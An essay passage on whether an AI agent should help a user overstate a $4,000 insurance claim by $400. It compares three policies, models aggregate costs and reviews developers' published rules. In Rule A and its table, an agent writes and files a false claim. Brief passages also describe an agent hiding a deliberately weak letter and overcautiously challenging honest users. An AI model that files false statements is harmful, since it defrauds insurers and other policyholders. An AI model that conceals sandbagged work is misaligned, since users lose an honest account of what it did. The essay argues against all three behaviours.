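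AI might affect those people most. Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted claims could normalise fraud (Hughes, 2026, *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*). A day later, Hughes went further in an opinion column for the same trade magazine, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (2026). Its headline suggests that the chatbot changes people's behaviour rather than only helping those who already meant to cheat.

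A chatbot might suggest a higher figure to someone who had planned to claim $4,000, and the person might accept it knowing it was false. Or the chatbot might put the wrong price in a draft that the claimant sends without checking. In the second case the claimant may only have been careless, which isn't fraud.

An experiment could distinguish these cases from ordinary padding with better tools, which a rise in AI-made documents can't do. Researchers could give volunteers a set of receipts, randomly assign half the volunteers a chatbot, and ask everyone to prepare a claim for a mock insurer. If the chatbot group claimed more than the receipts supported, the researchers could read the conversations to see whether the volunteer or the chatbot first suggested the extra money.

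Shops and marketplaces that give refunds based on a photograph of a broken product are as exposed to fake images as insurers are. The large American estimates of return fraud don't separate claims that use AI-made evidence from returns of worn clothes or empty boxes, so they can't show how much of the fraud involves AI.

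## Whether an AI agent should treat such cheating as minor

A company that makes AI agents has to decide in advance what its agent does when someone with $4,000 of receipts asks for a $4,400 claim. It could adopt one of three rules:

- Rule A: treat cheating a large institution as minor, as most users supposedly would, and help with it.
- Rule B: respond as if the victim were a private person losing the same sum.
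- Rule C: ignore the victim's size, and grade the act by the sum, who bears the loss, what lie it takes and what the law says.

| Victim of the overstatement | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Declines the extra $400 | Declines | Declines; a serious matter if the neighbour is poor |
| Family-run shop | Declines | Declines | Declines; more serious if the shop is struggling |
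| National insurer | Writes and files the $4,400 claim | Declines | Declines; less serious if rich owners bear the loss |
| Tax office | Overstates the deduction | Declines | Declines; the sum is only $88, but lying on a tax return is a crime |

Rules B and C give the same answer to all four requests, but they differ in how the agent judges the seriousness of a request. Rule B compares the insurer with "a private person" without specifying which one, and taking $400 from a neighbour who has $1,000 does far more harm than taking it from one who has $2 million. An agent using Rule C can distinguish these cases, but only if it knows who pays. It can look up whether policyholders own the insurer, but it usually can't find out how much money a neighbour has.

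### The case for treating it as minor

People cheat big firms more readily than small ones, but in the Martuza team's survey, nearly three quarters of people called deceiving a big firm and deceiving a small one equally unacceptable. An agent that serves people of every outlook arguably shouldn't enforce a stricter morality than theirs, but if it copied their behaviour, it would often do things they think are wrong.

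People may also expect more of a machine than of each other. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 British adults to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 with a stranger. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that a language model had chosen it on a person's behalf. Participants could earn an extra 50 pence by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the general view instead of their own. They rated the model's offers as less appropriate overall, although the most common answer was the same in both groups. The study tested fairness in splitting money, not honesty about a loss, but its result counts against assuming that people will tolerate from an agent whatever they tolerate from each other.

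A better argument for Rule A is that the harm is small. If wealthy shareholders absorb the $400, nobody's life gets noticeably worse, and the owner of the ruined equipment may badly need the money. A friend who helped with one such claim would do little damage.

Refusals can also do harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should avoid moralizing at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, adding too many warnings and assuming bad intentions unnecessarily. A lecture on insurance fraud doesn't help someone whose tools are under water, and it is even worse to accuse an honest claimant whose paperwork is messy.

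This is a good reason to decline briefly and politely, but not to write the false figure. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar example in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in which a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI wanted the model to decline in a few words, then offer help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate. It considered refusing without offering such help a mistake.

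People may also suspect that AI companies are protecting other companies. AI companies sell their models to insurers, banks and retailers, and they have an obvious interest in keeping those customers. A policyholder might reasonably ask why an agent won't help them cheat an insurer out of $400 but will draft the insurer's letters denying claims. The developer has to answer by showing that its agent is just as strict with an insurer that wants to cheat a policyholder, rather than by pointing to its own good intentions.

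### One answer for every similar request

A developer that trains a model to help people pad claims is deciding for everyone who asks, while a friend who helps with one claim is deciding only about that claim. Models don't always answer identical requests the same way, so the developer can't set a strict rule, but it can raise or lower how often the model helps.

Suppose an agent prepares a million claims a year, and 5 percent of its users ask it to add $400. Under rule A:

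- padded claims = 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- extra money paid out = 50,000 × $400 = $20 million a year

Some of these people would have padded their claims without the agent's help. If four fifths of them would have, the agent is responsible for only $4 million of the total. That is still ten thousand times the amount in the single case, and Glover's exception for a lone person running a heater during a power shortage doesn't apply.

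A defender of rule A can point out that the gains add up too, since 50,000 people each have $400 more. But other customers pay much of that money, along with a share of the insurer's expenses, and it goes to people willing to lie, who are not known to be any poorer than the people who pay.

A stronger objection is that an over-strict rule also applies to every user. If the same agent wrongly challenges 2 percent of the 950,000 users who didn't ask it to lie, it insults 19,000 honest people a year. The argument from numbers therefore supports accuracy more than strictness. An agent should object when the figure contradicts the receipts it has, not just because the user mentions insurance.

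A narrower version of rule A might permit padding only up to some small amount, and only against rich institutions. Users would soon learn the limit, and a tolerated $400 would become a standard supplement that anyone could add. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission rejected even a 1 percent margin of fraud for roughly this reason.

### Grievances an agent cannot check

Some users will say that their insurer cheated them first. Suppose 1,000 users tell an agent that their insurer underpaid them by $400 last year, and 300 of them are right. An agent that pads the next claim for all 1,000 helps 700 people take money they aren't owed. The share of false complaints will also grow, because more people will make the complaint once they learn that it gets the agent's help, while the number who were actually underpaid stays the same.

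Agents take people's word for many other things. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to tell a self-described shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could pose as one. OpenAI accepted this risk of human misuse because a model that avoided all such knowledge would be impractical.

Trusting the user brings a benefit in the shopkeeper's case that it doesn't bring in the policyholder's. An honest shopkeeper needs the list, and no other answer would serve as well. A policyholder who really is owed the $400 doesn't need a false figure, because the agent can ask for the money openly in a complaint or a covering letter.

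So even proof of the debt wouldn't change much. If last year's letters in the user's files plainly show the underpayment, the agent has better evidence for an honest demand and even less reason to disguise the debt as part of a claim for wet equipment.

A few grievances don't depend on the user's word. The German levy on Jews in 1938 was a public decree, so anyone could see that the state was robbing people who had no court to turn to. A rule against acting on unverified complaints leaves room for such cases, which are very far from an ordinary dispute over a claim.

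### When the agent tells the lie itself

Claim forms usually end with a box to tick to confirm that the details are true. If an agent has read the receipts and still enters $4,400 and ticks the box, it makes a statement it has every reason to think is false.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as praising an unwanted gift, and says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This applies to an insurer's claims handler as much as to a neighbour, since the agent interacts with both. A false statement to an insurer is still false, however large the company or wealthy its owners.

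An agent that passes on its owner's dishonest message is harder to excuse than a postal worker who delivers a dishonest letter. Both are only passing on someone else's words, but the agent has read the message and has the receipts.

Lawyers are a harder comparison because they speak for clients they believe to be guilty, and most people think the legal system is better for it. But under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly offer false evidence. A lawyer can argue that $4,000 is too low and the insurer should pay more, but can't hand over a receipt for $4,400 knowing that the client made it up. An agent could likewise bargain hard over what the equipment was worth while refusing to misstate what the owner paid for it.

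The argument applies fully when the agent files the claim itself, but much less when it drafts a letter for the owner to sign, because the owner then makes the statement. An argument for refusing to write such drafts as well has to rely on the harm, or on the ordinary view that knowingly helping someone lie for money is also wrong.

### What happens to honest claims

Insurers pay attention to where claims come from. If they learn that agents slightly misrepresent the facts whenever users ask, they will trust every claim submitted through an agent a little less, including the honest ones.

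Suppose everyone who claims through an agent has really lost $4,000, but some add $400. The insurer can't tell which, so it scales down all the claims until the average payment is $4,000. If 30 percent pad:

- average claim = $4,000 + 0.3 × $400 = $4,120
- share of each claim the insurer pays = 4,000 ÷ 4,120 = 97.1 percent
- honest claimant receives $3,883
- padding claimant receives $4,272

| Share who pad | Honest claimant receives | Padding claimant receives |
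|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,960 | $4,356 |
| 30% | $3,883 | $4,272 |
| 60% | $3,774 | $4,151 |
| Almost everyone | $3,636 | $4,000 |

In this example, honest claimants pay for the padding directly. They would always get more by padding too, $396 more when one claimant in ten pads and $364 more when almost everyone does. When almost everyone pads, people who pad get only the $4,000 they really lost, and people who tell the truth get less.

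Real insurers can't deduct 3 percent from a valid claim, because they owe the full loss. They are more likely to ask for extra documents, send an assessor or delay payment. Honest claimants then lose time instead of money, though a self-employed person left without equipment may lose both.

An honest agent that only drafts a claim can't stop the owner from changing the figure before sending the form. But when the agent files the claim itself, the insurer can learn that the figure matches the receipts the agent saw, though those receipts could be forged. If an insurer found such claims more reliable than average, it could pay them faster, which would benefit honest users.

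Concern for trust is, if anything, a reason for agents to be more careful with large institutions than with neighbours. A national insurer receives thousands of claims through the same agent and has the records to notice a pattern, whereas a neighbour receives perhaps one claim in a lifetime.

### Grading the wrong as a judge would

Criminal courts have long dealt with the problem that rule C raises, because they punish thefts from victims of every kind. In England, stealing £400 from a supermarket chain is the same offence as stealing it from a neighbour. Some ways of cheating institutions are separate crimes, such as tax evasion in many countries and insurance fraud in New Jersey, but lawmakers created these offences to protect the institutions, not to excuse people who cheat them.

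Judges consider the victim's circumstances when sentencing. The English guideline for general theft has four categories of harm, based mainly on value. A theft of up to £500 normally belongs in the lowest category, but moves up one if the victim suffers significant additional harm, such as distress or damage to a business. The guideline for theft from shops includes a greater impact on the victim because of the size or type of business. Theft from a small shop can therefore be treated as more serious than the same theft from a chain, but only because it does the small shop more damage.

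The American federal guideline for fraud also starts from the loss. In the 2025 edition, the recommended sentence begins to rise once the loss exceeds $6,500, so a $400 overstatement adds nothing. The guideline adds two levels to the seriousness of the offence if the fraud causes even one victim substantial financial hardship, and four if it substantially endangers the solvency of a listed company or of an organisation with at least 1,000 employees. A large victim can therefore make a fraud more serious, but a padded claim for tools will not bankrupt an insurer.

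An agent needs to judge how serious a wrong is because that affects how it should respond, even though it doesn't sentence anyone. Suppose the receipts for an insurance claim come to $4,000. If the owner types $4,040, the agent need only ask whether that's a typing error. If the owner wants $4,400, the agent can prepare the $4,000 claim and say that it has left out the rest. If the owner asks for forged receipts for a $40,000 fire that never happened, the agent should stop working on the claim, whoever the insurer is.

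Judges also hear both sides and see evidence of the victim's losses before deciding how serious the cheating was, whereas an agent hears from one user. The agent should therefore rely mostly on what it can see, such as the amount, the kind of lie and the law, and less on guesses about who will end up paying. This makes rule B better for deciding whether to help and rule C better for deciding how seriously to take the request.

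### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists harm minimization among the five core values of the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026. Harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and the value of care includes attention to the people affected. Higher premiums are a foreseeable result of padding insurance claims, so both values seem to cover a loss spread across many people as well as a neighbour's loss. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new edition also puts more emphasis on obeying applicable laws, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Anthropic wants Claude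 to disregard a business customer's instructions if following them would cause significant harm to third parties. A loss of $400 spread over a million policyholders may not count as significant, so Anthropic's near-ban on lying gives the clearer answer here. Neither company can guarantee that its models will behave as intended, and Anthropic acknowledges on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

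### Users who switch to a laxer model

If one agent declines, the owner can try another. People seem to like dishonest agents when they stand to gain. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred agents that had lied, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

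Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model mathematically how such choices might play out over a long time. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Some are selfish and always take advantage when they can. The others are "conditional cooperators", who cooperate if they think the other person probably will. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

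Each person then chooses an AI to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or not. Each person sees which AI the other has chosen, so choosing the moral AI is a believable promise to cooperate.

The promise is valuable because it makes cooperation possible with fewer conditional cooperators. In Ao and Wu's numerical illustration, two people who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who don't get 1 each. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators get satisfaction worth another 3 points when both people cooperate. Without AI, cooperation is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators, but with the moral AI, just over a sixth is enough.

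But selfish people can see the promise too. They keep the unconstrained AI, exploit the people who have tied their own hands, and earn more. Ao and Wu assume that the types who earn more become more common over time, which gradually removes the demand for the moral AI. With *x* as the share of conditional cooperators, their formula for these payoffs (when *x* is between one sixth and one half) gives:

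- share of conditional cooperators who use the moral AI = 1 − (1 − *x*) ÷ 5*x*

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Share of everyone using it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% |
| One sixth | 0% | 0% |

Use of the moral AI eventually falls to zero. If people can only sometimes see which AI a stranger has chosen, the moral AI loses its appeal earlier, while conditional cooperators are still more common.

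The outcome can change if people are free to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. In one stable pattern, everybody uses the moral AI, including selfish people, because no one would deal with them otherwise. Nobody exploits anyone, and conditional cooperators don't die out. Ao and Wu show that this pattern is possible but not that it will arise, since other stable patterns still favour selfish people.

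Insurers are better able to refuse than the strangers in the model. They could accept automatic filings only from agents that have passed an honesty test, and ask everyone else for more evidence. They have good reason to do this, and the agents that passed could then offer users automatic filing, which laxer agents couldn't. An insurer could abuse this power by approving only agents that never contest its decisions, so someone independent should do the testing.

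An honest agent also gives up less than Ao and Wu's moral AI, which must cooperate even with someone who is cheating its user. A policyholder's agent can refuse to lie and still appeal an unfair decision as far as the ombudsman.

Some users will leave anyway. If every one of them got the same false claim from a competitor, declining would prevent no loss, and the only reason left to decline would be that the agent shouldn't lie or help someone lie. It seems unlikely that every refused user would switch over a one-off $400, because people use an agent for many other things and switching takes some effort. But nobody has measured how many would, so a developer shouldn't assume that every refusal prevents a padded claim.

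### Whether a reminder would be enough

Under a softer policy, the agent would remind the owner to be honest, then write down whatever figure they give. This would avoid refusals, and it sounds sensible to anyone who thinks people pad claims because they forget who pays.

In a field experiment published in 2022, Martuza and colleagues tested the idea on 5,704 customers of a large Nordic insurer who were filing claims online. Some had to sign a declaration at the beginning of the form. Others saw a message about what most customers do, or one appealing to solidarity, and some saw a combination. The team compared five indicators of possible fraud and found no significant improvement from any message or combination.

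The messages' one effect was that customers who received them wrote longer descriptions of their losses. The messages may also have worked in opposite directions for customers of different ages and degrees of loyalty, but the team noticed this only when exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a fresh test. The experiment could also have missed a small change in actual lying, because the indicators only suggest fraud. It is still the most relevant evidence available, since these were real claims for real money.

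In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a tax or insurance form instead of at the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which all five co-wrote, reports no such effect in five related experiments. The effect also failed to appear when the team repeated one of the original experiments with a large sample.

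Honesty oaths have worked better, at least online. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who then had a chance to evade a tax in an experimental task. About half the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. Some reminders can therefore work, though their effect evidently depends on the wording.

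But even the best oath left about half the evasion in place. An insurer has to rely on such methods because it can't see what the customer knows. An agent that has the receipts can compare them with the figure, so it doesn't need an oath.

### Helping with the true part

The agent should decline the extra $400 in one or two sentences, then put most of its effort into the claim itself. It lists each ruined item with its receipt, attaches the photographs, quotes the part of the policy that covers water damage and fills in the form for $4,000.

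A good agent would also look for money the owner had missed. If the policy covers substitute equipment and the owner rented some for six days at $50 a day, the owner can honestly claim $4,300. If the policy pays for new replacements, the true figure could exceed the $4,400 the owner first had in mind. People sometimes pad a claim because they feel, correctly, that the receipts don't cover everything they lost.

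The agent might write, "I've claimed $4,000, the total of your receipts. If you send me invoices for any other costs, such as equipment hire, I'll check whether the policy covers them." The message doesn't mention fraud or question the owner's character. If the owner replies that $4,400 is the price of new equipment, the agent can say so on the form and let the insurer decide.

The message also tells the owner what the agent has left out. Filing for $4,000 without telling the owner would deceive them, even though the claim itself would be honest. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means being open that it isn't helping with part of a task, even if it doesn't explain why. The agent also shouldn't hand over a deliberately weak claim letter while implying that it has done its best.

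The agent should warn the owner once that the lie could cost them the whole $4,000. Repeating the warning after the owner has accepted the honest figure would be nagging.

Suppose the owner takes the draft, changes the total to $4,400 and sends it. The agent can't prevent this, and declining to help doesn't oblige it to report the owner to the insurer. Most people wouldn't expect a friend who refused to help pad a bill to tell the neighbour about it. But if the owner later asks the agent to answer the insurer's questions, it shouldn't confirm the false total. It can leave that question for the owner to answer, or stop handling the claim.

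### Applying the same standard to institutions

In the reverse case, the owner has lost $4,000 and has the receipts to prove it. An employee of the insurer asks an agent to write that the policy covers only $3,600, although both can see that it covers the full loss. The lie is again worth $400, but this time one person bears the whole loss.

Rule B requires the agent to decline, just as it would for the policyholder. Rule C treats the insurer's lie as more serious than the policyholder's if the owner has little money. The argument from numbers also applies, because an insurer can make the same request thousands of times. If it used one agent to underpay 5,000 claims by $400 each, its customers would lose $2 million a year.

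The insurer may also bargain hard by arguing that the equipment was old, asking for proof of purchase or applying an exclusion that really is in the policy. The agent can help with all of this, since it also helps the policyholder argue for the highest honest valuation.

Published rules may protect some customers better than others. Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to use Claude for clearly illegal actions against users, including breaking consumer protection law. This rule covers a policyholder who chats with the insurer's Claude-based assistant. It doesn't cover one who receives a letter that an employee wrote with Claude's help, because that policyholder isn't a user and has to rely on Anthropic's broader rules about honesty and harm to third parties. Since both lose $400, an agent's developer should give them the same protection.

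Researchers could measure whether AI companies favour other companies. They could write several hundred pairs of requests with the same documents and equally blunt wording. In one request, a policyholder would overstate a loss by $400, and in the other, an insurer would understate it by the same amount. If an agent declined to help with 95 percent of the policyholders' lies but only 60 percent of the insurers', the suspicion would be justified, and the remedy would be to make the agent stricter with insurers.
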